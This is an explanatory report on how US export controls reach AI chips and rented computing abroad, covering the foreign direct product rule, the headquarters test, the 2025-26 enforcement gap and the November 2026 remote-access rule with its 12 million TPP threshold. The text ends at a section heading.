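# Extraterritorial export controls on AI firms operating abroad

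## What does it mean for export controls to reach abroad?

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries. Governments use them for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are dual-use because the same chip can train a chatbot or help design a missile. An export control is extraterritorial when it still binds people after the goods have left the country, or when it binds foreigners who never dealt with the exporting state. For example, a company in Kuala Lumpur may need the US government's permission to sell a used AI server to its neighbor, and a founder who moves an AI company from Beijing to Singapore may still need permission from the Chinese government.

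The United States and China both write rules of this kind for AI. American technology goes into most of the chips that AI developers want, so the United States can bind foreign firms by controlling what they buy. China relies mainly on its authority over its own firms, founders and engineers.

### The American rules and their vocabulary

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act also lets BIS officials work abroad, where they investigate, check buyers before approving exports and inspect goods after delivery. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that sets out what they cover, these officials are to follow the host government's laws "to the extent possible".

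That part also defines exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as emailing a controlled chip design to Taipei. Showing the design to a foreign engineer on a work visa in California also counts. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to the engineer's own country. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from a dealer in Singapore to a data center in Malaysia. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur sells its AI servers to another firm in the same building, that is a transfer even if the machines stay in the same rack.

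A license is BIS's permission for an export, a reexport or some other regulated activity. Many items that are "subject to the EAR" do not need one, and BIS says a relatively small share of exports and reexports require an application. To determine whether a license is needed, a seller looks up the item's classification on the Commerce Control List, then checks which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. Even when an item needs a license because of its classification and destination, a standing exception may allow the seller to ship it without applying.

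The last of those checks can trigger an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with the item. It can apply even when the item and the country alone would not require a license. End-use controls usually depend on what the seller knows, and BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts", so a chip dealer cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking about a data center's customers.

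Whether an exporter gets a required license depends partly on BIS's review policy, which the agency announces in advance for each class of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under a presumption of approval, they expect to grant the license unless they find a reason not to, and under case-by-case review they start with neither expectation. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must meet security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The chips still needed a license afterward, but the chance of getting one changed, which may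 matter more to a buyer in Shenzhen than the wording of the control.

### Five things a rule can attach to

Once a chip or an engineer has left the country, a government needs a basis for jurisdiction if it wants to keep regulating. The five possible bases are the item, the place, the firm's headquarters or owner, the person doing the work, and the transaction.

The simplest basis for control is the item itself. BIS claims authority over all US-origin items "wherever located", and under its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* an American item stays covered however many times people resell it. Suppose a dealer in Dubai buys an AI server built in Texas and sells it to a cloud company in India, which later sells it to a lab in Vietnam. Both resales are reexports, even if the lab has never dealt with an American. Foreign-made goods can also come under the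 EAR if they contain enough controlled American content or if someone made them with certain American technology. The EAR reach chips from factories in Taiwan through the second route, called the foreign direct product rule.

A rule can also apply because of where the chips are going. In November 2026 BIS began to require a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw a higher than normal risk that buyers would divert them to others. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the requirement and, following an executive order, uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI". A Brazilian-owned cloud company that orders such chips now depends on an American license because of where it is located.

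A control based on a firm's headquarters, by contrast, applies wherever the firm operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) introduced this test for advanced chips in a rule published in October 2023. It applies to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a license for chips that a German firm in the same city can buy without one.

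Export controls can also apply to a company abroad because of who owns it, regardless of where it is based. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm in which they hold 50 percent or more. Suppose a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist, owns half of a joint venture in Penang. The joint venture would face the same restrictions, even if BIS had never named it. BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, during trade negotiations with China (Federal Register, 2025). In mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier expected the rule to take effect again automatically when the suspension ended, unless the talks or something else led to a further delay.

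The fourth candidate is the person, since the EAR restrict certain activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world. BIS's *Coverage of more than exports* lists these activities as work related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or missiles, and to certain military-intelligence users and uses. An American engineer living in Singapore who tunes a model for one of those military-intelligence agencies may need a license even if every chip in the project is foreign.

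The last trigger is a transaction, which can occur after the goods have been in the same building for years. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center abroad that received its chips lawfully may still need a license once it starts to supply large amounts of computing under contract to a company headquartered in China. China's decision on Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, also depended on a transaction, the company's sale to a foreign buyer.

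Officials usually combine these bases for control. For example, the control on rented computing requires an advanced chip that is subject to the EAR, a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing, and a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the listed countries. The EAR impose no duties when neither the item nor the activity is subject to them, so a Chinese lab that rented chips made without any American technology would fall outside this control, however large the contract.

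### Branches and subsidiaries

A company can operate in another country through a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is the company itself, working from a foreign office. A subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns in whole or in part, usually formed under the law of the country where it operates. When a rule applies to persons, this difference can determine whether it covers the foreign operation.

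For most of its rules on the activities of U.S. persons, BIS defines them as citizens, permanent residents, certain protected individuals such as refugees, anyone in the United States, and companies organized under American law, "including foreign branches". The definition does not cover companies organized abroad, even when an American parent owns them. An American AI lab's London branch is therefore a U.S. person, but a British company that the lab forms and wholly owns is not, although any Americans on its staff are. The Justice Department makes the same distinction in a separate regulation, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. Under that regulation, a subsidiary formed abroad is a foreign person "regardless of the degree of ownership", and the American subsidiary of a company from a "country of concern" is a U.S. person.

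An American company cannot escape the EAR just by forming a subsidiary, because the items it sells may still be covered. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over reexports without a license. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS had put one of their customers on the Entity List, and the companies moved assembly and testing of partly American-made equipment to South Korea to keep the business. Their compliance staff reasoned that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Importers use that test to determine a product's country of origin, but it does not appear in the EAR. BIS treated the machines as American and imposed the maximum penalty, twice the value of the sales.

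The headquarters test treats branches and subsidiaries alike. A Chinese lab cannot avoid it by incorporating a subsidiary in Singapore, because the test depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The U.S. person definition, by contrast, does not cover an American company's foreign subsidiaries. The rules differ because the headquarters test restricts what others may supply to the subsidiary, while the U.S. person rule governs a person's own conduct. Applying the U.S. person rule to an American company's British subsidiary would mean giving orders to a company created under British law.

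### Home, host and supplier

If a Chinese AI lab trains a model on American-designed chips that it rents in Malaysia, three governments have some claim on the training run. China is the home state, where the lab has its headquarters. Malaysia is the host state, where the data center is. The United States is the supplier state, because its technology is in the chips.

The three governments have quite different powers. China can give orders to the lab and its managers, and can punish them at home. Malaysia controls the site, and only its police and courts can act there without permission. The United States has no general authority over the lab. Its controls apply to the chips, and so to those who handle them, namely the Malaysian operator and whoever sold the operator its servers. BIS can fine those who break the rules and bar them from receiving American exports. For a data center that needs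 new chips every few years, losing access to those exports is probably a bigger threat than a fine.

The operator may also face conflicting demands from two governments. Under the EAR, obeying either American rules or local law does not excuse anyone from obeying the other. If Malaysia forbade something BIS required, the operator would have to break one country's rules or give up the business.

If an American lab trains on the same chips at a campus in the Gulf, the Gulf state is the host, and the United States is both home and supplier. The lab would still be an American company if it switched to chips with no American technology in them, and its chips would still be subject to the EAR if it moved its headquarters to the Gulf. Neither move alone would free it from American control, whereas the Chinese lab in Malaysia would escape that control if it found another source of chips.

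Holding both positions also lets a government favor its own firms. When BIS imposed its license requirement on chips for Malaysia and the four other countries, it exempted chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if those companies meet reporting requirements. Two data centers in Johor can therefore face different American rules because of where their owners are based. The two kinds of power are still separate. A government can use its control over goods to deny chips to any firm that needs them, but to order a firm to stop a training run abroad, it needs authority over the firm or the people who work there.

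### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS adds the headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.
- October 2024: BIS creates its program for approving foreign data centers in advance.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that it never enforces.
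- April 2026: China issues its decision on Manus.
- November 2026: BIS extends its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

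## How does the foreign direct product rule reach chips made outside the United States?

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, and many never enter the United States. An ordinary export control would not cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, because the chip was not exported from the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers such chips because their makers used American technology, software or equipment.

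The foreign direct product rule is a group of related rules, each for particular goods or buyers, in section 734.9 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (h) deals with AI chips, and BIS calls it the advanced computing rule.

### The two-part test

Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made item comes under the EAR if it meets both a "product scope" and a "destination scope". The product scope concerns what the item is and how the manufacturer made it. The destination scope concerns where it is going and who will receive it.

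To meet the product scope, an item must belong to one of the listed classes. The main ones are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The list also includes the technology for making both. Related classes with the suffix ".z" cover other products that contain these chips, such as servers with encryption functions. A chip's class depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of each operation. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip that performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of about 15,800.

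The item must also have an American link in its production, such as being the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, including the programs that engineers use to lay out a chip. An earlier text of BIS's *§ 734.9* defines a direct product as the immediate product of the technology or software, "including processes and services". A chip also has this link if the factory that makes it, or a "major component" of that factory, is itself the direct product of listed American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A machine built in Japan from controlled American designs would count. A chipmaker that replaced nearly all its American tools could still be covered because of one essential piece of testing equipment.

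The destination scope used to exclude many sales. The November 2024 text covered chips bound for countries in three of the EAR's groups, with exceptions for some allies, and chips bound anywhere for a company that meets the headquarters test. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) replaced the list of countries with "any location worldwide". BIS kept this change when it repealed most of that rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The destination of an advanced AI chip made with American technology therefore no longer affects whether the EAR apply.

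The foreign direct product rule establishes only that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to an item. To find out whether a sale needs a license, the seller must then go through the same checks as for goods made in Texas. If a Taiwanese distributor sells a covered GPU to a university in Tokyo, for example, the GPU is subject to the EAR but the sale normally needs no license.

Paragraph (h) can apply to technology that Chinese engineers create. If a company in Shanghai uses American software to design an advanced chip and sends the design files to a factory in Taiwan, the files themselves can be a foreign direct product, which makes them subject to American law.

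A distributor may not know how a supplier made a chip, so BIS offers a model certificate in which the supplier states that the item would be subject to the EAR. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not consider it a sufficient check on its own.

### How it differs from the de minimis rule

Foreign-made goods can also come under the EAR because of the American parts inside them. The de minimis rule exempts such goods when controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. For example, if a Korean company sells a $200,000 machine containing $30,000 worth of controlled American parts, the share is 15 percent, so the machine comes under the EAR if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to Vietnam.

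A GPU from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, so its share of American content under the de minimis rule could be zero. The foreign direct product rule can still cover that GPU, because it has no percentage threshold and depends on how the manufacturer made the chip. A seller therefore has to check both rules.

BIS also removes the de minimis exemption for some uses, such as those covered by its November 2026 control on data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. Under that control, according to Morrison Foerster, a covered American chip stays controlled even when it is part of a foreign-made product.

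### How the rule grew

The first version of the foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and for about sixty years the rule covered mainly military goods, satellites and products under strict national security controls. This older approach was narrow. Under the national security version, which survives in section 734.9, the foreign-made item must itself be under national security controls, come from particularly sensitive American technology, and be going to a country on a short list.

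In 2020 BIS wrote a version of the rule aimed at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, that no longer required the product itself to be sensitive. Almost any item could come under the EAR if its maker had used listed American technology and Huawei was a party to the sale. BIS later brought an enforcement action under this version against Seagate, a maker of hard drives. Seagate had sold Huawei drives that most buyers could get without a license, but it had made them with machines that were products of listed American technology.

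In February 2022, BIS gathered the different versions of the rule into section 734.9 (BIS, 2022). Three weeks later, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, it announced two more versions for Russia and Belarus. BIS also extended the Huawei approach in 2022 to Chinese organizations it linked to advanced computing or weapons of mass destruction, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

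BIS issued the rule for AI chips in October 2022, together with one for supercomputers. The AI chip rule returned to the older method of naming sensitive products, but it applied to any buyer in the places it covered, whether or not BIS had listed the buyer. At first it covered only China, including Hong Kong, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy the same chips. In October 2023, BIS added the headquarters test and many more destination countries.

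In December 2024, BIS created two more foreign direct product rules and added 140 organizations to the Entity List. The stated goal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI. One rule covers foreign-made chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for a group of allied countries, and the other covers sales to certain listed chip factories and their suppliers. By then, BIS was controlling both the chips and the machines that could make a Chinese substitute.

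The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a foreign direct product rule for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable AI models. If a French company had trained such a model in Norway on covered chips, the weights could have been subject to the EAR, and so could a version that someone else later fine-tuned. BIS repealed its control on model weights in November 2026 without having enforced it.

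### A GPU on its way to Malaysia

In a hypothetical example, a California company designs a GPU for data centers. A Taiwanese factory makes it, a Mexican company builds it into a server, and a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor buys the server in December 2026.

The California company first sends its design files to Taiwan. This is an ordinary export of American technology, so the foreign direct product rule does not yet apply. The files are on the Commerce Control List because they are for making a 3A090 chip. But Taiwan is not among the destinations for which BIS requires a license for such technology, so the company can normally send the files without one.

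Once the factory has made the chip, the foreign direct product rule applies. The chip meets the product scope through its American design and probably also through the factory's equipment, and any destination meets the destination scope. The factory can still send the chip to Mexico without a license because Mexico is not on the list of restricted destinations. It would need a license if the Mexican server builder had a Chinese parent.

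At this step, factories must also presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in class 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class of AI chip, unless they can overcome the presumption. BIS (2026) lists three ways to do so, which depend on whether BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer or the company that packages the chip. The presumption changes little for a real data-center GPU, which belongs in that class anyway. It matters more when an unfamiliar designer orders a chip and describes it as something weaker.

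The chip remains under American jurisdiction when it is built into a server in Mexico. Paragraph (h) expressly covers chips that will be built into a computer, and the finished server has its own controlled class. If the server were assembled in Thailand instead, the chip would need a license or an exception to enter the country. BIS's Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, as written in January 2025, lets private companies receive chips to make or store products for customers outside Macau and Country Group D:5, if they keep count of what enters and leaves each facility. BIS kept the exception when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

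In the last step, the Mexican company sells the server to the data center in Johor. Shipping it from Mexico to Malaysia is a reexport, and since November 19, 2026 this has required a license because of the destination. The Mexican company must get the license even though neither it nor its customer is American. Reselling the server to another Malaysian company would also require a license. A separate license requirement applies if the data center plans to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

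The answer depends heavily on who owns the data center, as the table shows.

| Ultimate parent of the data center in Johor | November 17, 2023 to November 18, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | No license in practice | License required |
| American | No license in practice | No license, if the seller meets the reporting requirements |
| Chinese | License required, though sellers were unsure of this from May 2025 to May 2026 | License required |

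### Buyers with Chinese parents

The headquarters test applies whenever a company that meets it is a party to the sale, whether as purchaser, intermediary, final recipient or end user. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the test by having a German distributor place the order if the seller knows who will use the chips. In practice the seller has to trace ownership up through holding companies, which may be in countries with little public information about shareholders. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, advises exporters to check all their customers this way, wherever those customers operate.

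An exporter's chance of getting a license now depends partly on the buyer's location. The January 2026 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese cloud company may have a better chance of getting H200s in Shenzhen than in Kuala Lumpur.

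A chip qualifies for the easier review only if shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exports do not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips in the United States, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. BIS could have set similar conditions for subsidiaries in Malaysia, so their harsher treatment looks like a policy choice.

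The foreign direct product rule gives BIS jurisdiction over H200s shipped from Taiwan to China, whether they go directly or through the United States, but the licensing policy depends on the route. Direct shipments face a presumption of denial, while shipments that first enter the United States can qualify for case-by-case review. This gives companies a reason to bring the chips into the United States, where officials and laboratories can inspect them.

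### The enforcement gap of 2025 and 2026

For about a year, sellers could doubt whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips because of how BIS had arranged its rules. When the test took effect on November 17, 2023, BIS put the license requirement in a section about end users. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another section, as part of a new worldwide license requirement. A separate rule for Chinese subsidiaries seemed unnecessary because every buyer outside the United States was to need a license or an exception.

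In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. It did not explain whether the older requirement that the rule had incorporated still applied. A seller in Singapore could read the announcement to mean that chips for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a license.

In late May 2026, an unsigned paper circulated in Washington warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On May 31, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). According to the guidance, sellers had needed a license to sell to these buyers since November 2023 and still did. BIS had stopped enforcing the requirement only for other buyers. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covers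 servers and other products that contain the chips.

Critics disputed the claim that nothing had changed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, argued in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the Commerce Department had partly suspended the control and left a loophole. Financial News (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought it "highly likely" that Chinese companies had bought large quantities of Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses.

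BIS has the better legal argument, because its May 2025 announcement concerned new requirements and this one was eighteen months old. Some evidence also suggests that officials had not abandoned it. Tolomia (2026) reports in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* that a Nvidia official told Reuters the department had already informed the company of the requirement in a letter. But the server makers and distributors who resell Nvidia's chips may not have seen that letter. To work out the law themselves, they had to know that one part of a paragraph was older than the rest, and Crowell & Moring describe real uncertainty in the trade. The critics therefore have a stronger case on enforcement, since a requirement will stop few sales if sellers reasonably doubt it and officials do not publicly confirm it for a year.

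The guidance left those sales in place. Data center operators acting in good faith could, "until further notice", keep using and servicing the chips they already had. FDD wanted the government to begin revoking access to chips that Chinese firms had obtained unlawfully. BIS included directions for companies that want to disclose their own violations, which fits its view that some past sales had been illegal. For later sales, Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warns that BIS could impose penalties on a strict liability basis, meaning that it would not have to prove that the seller knew a license was needed.

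McGuire also said that chip factories such as TSMC in Taiwan no longer had to apply heightened scrutiny to ensure their most advanced chips were not going to Chinese shell companies, a weakness the guidance did not address. The November 2026 rule partly addressed this by reducing the ways factories can overcome the presumption about advanced chips. By repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the source of the confusion about subsidiaries.

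### How many chips got through?

The only published figure for the gap is very rough. An unnamed person in the chip industry with deep knowledge of the supply chain told Reuters that sellers had exported hundreds of thousands of chips during the year. Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* and other outlets' reports repeated the figure, but they add no evidence because they all rely on the same person, who did not publicly explain how they reached it.

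Other evidence suggests the same thing but doesn't provide a count. FDD noted a surge in purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate. But the region was having a data center boom, so orders from American and local companies would also have raised the total. McGuire was making an informed judgment about what Chinese companies probably did when they saw the opportunity. A firm estimate would require shipment records matched to each buyer's ultimate parent. Until someone publishes one, "hundreds of thousands" is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

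The figure also excludes smuggling, in which people hide the real buyer or destination from the seller or officials, so any chips smuggled into China would add to the estimate. During the gap, subsidiaries could buy chips openly in their own names and run them in Malaysia. A clear statement of the law can stop open purchases by companies that want to obey it, but stopping smuggling takes inspections and investigations.

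### Chips the rule cannot reach

The foreign direct product rule does not apply to a chip made without any listed American technology, software or equipment, so the United States cannot use the rule to control who buys that chip, even if it outperforms Nvidia's best. Few advanced chips are likely to meet that standard today. The factory would need a complete set of essential machines, including testers, made without controlled American technology, and the designers would need software that meets the same condition.

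The foreign direct product rule can cover chips sold under a Chinese brand. When BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning makes sense if Huawei or its manufacturers used American software or equipment, because an Ascend chip could then be a foreign direct product. However, BIS has little power to stop anyone inside China from using one.

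How much this limit matters depends on how good the alternatives are. FDD cites a New York Times report from June 2026 that the Chinese military kept trying to buy Nvidia chips while Huawei processors made up a growing share of those it used. FDD takes this as a sign that China still lacked domestic substitutes at the high end. The rule gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop such substitutes, and chipmakers elsewhere a reason to prefer tools without American technology.

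BIS can also pressure companies that use chips outside the rule. It warned in the same period that it may add a foreign company to the Entity List for training AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if no one has violated an export rule. This threat works only on companies that still need to buy American products.

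## Can a state control computing power that is rented and never shipped?

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI lab that could not buy advanced American chips could usually rent them. The lab sent its code and data over the internet to a data center in, say, Malaysia, trained its model on the chips there, and downloaded the result. The foreign direct product rule gave the United States jurisdiction over those chips, but American export law dealt with sending things to people, and the Malaysian operator had sent the lab nothing that BIS controlled.

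### Why renting was not exporting

In 2008 a company asked whether the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, in which a customer's program runs on many loosely connected machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to one set of facts. It said that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR because the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

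Under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software, or an unpublished manual for using the system, would still be exporting. Separate restrictions on U.S. persons also still required American providers to get a license if they knew their service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

BIS was also answering a question about a particular kind of business. The company had said that providers could not see what their customers ran, and that cloud systems spread work so widely that nobody could tell which machine a user had reached. BIS warned that other facts might lead to other obligations, and the facts are rather different when a lab leases a thousand GPUs in one building for a year.

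BIS extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign customer who used a program on an American server without downloading it had not received an export of software. In its client alert *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with allowing the online software industry to grow quickly, since companies did not have to treat each customer's visit as a possible export. The firm also writes that the same approach became a problem after 2022, because BIS had stopped shipments of advanced GPUs to China but Chinese companies could generally still use those GPUs remotely, in the United States or a third country.

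### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The US government first tried to identify the customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule covering both, mainly to collect information. It would have applied to American providers and their foreign resellers, but not to an independent Malaysian cloud company, for example. BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The 2021 order remained in effect, but Latham & Watkins do not list a general customer-identification duty among the rules for cloud companies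 in March 2026.

BIS could also attach conditions to individual licenses. Under its January 2026 policy on chips for China, BIS requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. These conditions apply only to buyers who need a license.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, would let the government regulate remote access directly under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a covered item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Negligent access would count, although the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability.

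The definition covers more than Chinese users, AI and chips, so BIS would have to write regulations to determine which items and customers needed a license. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate version mentions training AI models that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations, and a 2024 version mentioned quantum computers.

The House had passed that earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The 2026 vote was 369 to 22. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement from June, still described the bill as a way to close a dangerous loophole. In early December the subject came up in connection with the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate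 Banking Committee, had backed a group of bills on chip sales to China. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also contains language on remote access to overseas data centers, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, supports that language. As of December 4, 2026, none of these measures had become law.

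### What section 744.24 requires

By then the executive branch had issued the interim final rule of November 2026, which adds section 744.24 to the EAR. The rule took effect on publication, and BIS is collecting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

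The new section creates an end-use control. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the items to supply a significant volume of computing to companies that meet the headquarters test, most of them Chinese. The data center can be in any foreign country and have any owner.

"Significant" means an aggregate TPP (the total for all the chips) of more than 12 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers a single data center or several "linked data centers", meaning sites an operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

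Suppose a company in Helsinki buys 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2027 to serve European customers. The seller needs no license. A year later the company agrees to let a lab in Shanghai use 700 chips, which come to about 11 million TPP, so it still needs no license. If it raises the number to 1,000, or adds 100 at a linked site in Stockholm, the total exceeds 12 million TPP and it must apply to BIS first.

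The chips in Helsinki are still in the same building, but their use has changed. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies to such changes even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A firm that buys used servers from a bankrupt operator is therefore bound by the restriction too. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to apply for a license.

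The knowledge requirement protects sellers who had no reason to suspect a Chinese customer. But the EAR define knowledge broadly, and the control covers indirect as well as direct access. If a Chinese lab rented through a reseller in Dubai, for example, the operator would still have to consider who was behind the contract. In 2009, BIS told a provider that it did not need to consider nationality, but it now requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns them.

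The loss of the de minimis exemption also depends on knowledge of a prohibited use, which can arise at any point in the supply chain. The control does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, although AI chips need it.

BIS excludes "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, posts or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. It reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion allows a Chinese video app to keep running its feed from a data center in Europe, but the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. To rely on the exclusion, an operator needs some idea what its customer is running, which the company in 2008 said providers could not see. The practical answer may be for the customer to make a promise in the contract, though BIS could still ask what the operator did to check it.

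BIS will review applications case by case, which produces an odd result. If a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary wants to own H200s in a third country, its supplier faces a presumption of denial, but there is no such presumption if the subsidiary wants to rent a thousand of them from a local operator.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

Nvidia's H100, the chip that AI companies bought in the largest numbers in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H200, which differs mainly in its memory. The threshold is therefore

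12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. For that chip the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips.

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so five racks would be enough to cross the BIS threshold. The number of chips needed to cross it will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold. By 2030, renting a cluster that counts as significant today may be ordinary business.

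760 H100s is very few compared with the number in frontier clusters. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 chips of the H100 generation, and xAI and its competitors have since built larger ones. The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a more revealing comparison because it used so few chips. It reported training DeepSeek-V3, the model behind much of its fame in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but about the same TPP.

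| Installation | Number of chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in H100s | about 760 | 12 million | 1 |
| Threshold, in B200s | about 333 | 12 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| xAI's Memphis cluster in 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1.6 billion | 130 |

DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the whole run, or just under two months on its cluster. On 750 H100s, just below the threshold, the same work would take about five months if the software ran equally efficiently. So a patient lab as skilled as DeepSeek could still train a model of late-2024 quality on chips rented without a license. It could not train a model close to the 2026 frontier that way in a useful time. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the experiments that precede a training run, and the lab would have little capacity left for those.

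A lab might also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. That would give it plenty of capacity for experiments and for answering users' questions, since those tasks divide easily among sites. Training one large model across them would be harder because the chips must exchange data constantly. Connecting the sites for training would also risk turning them into linked data centers.

### The control still attaches to the hardware

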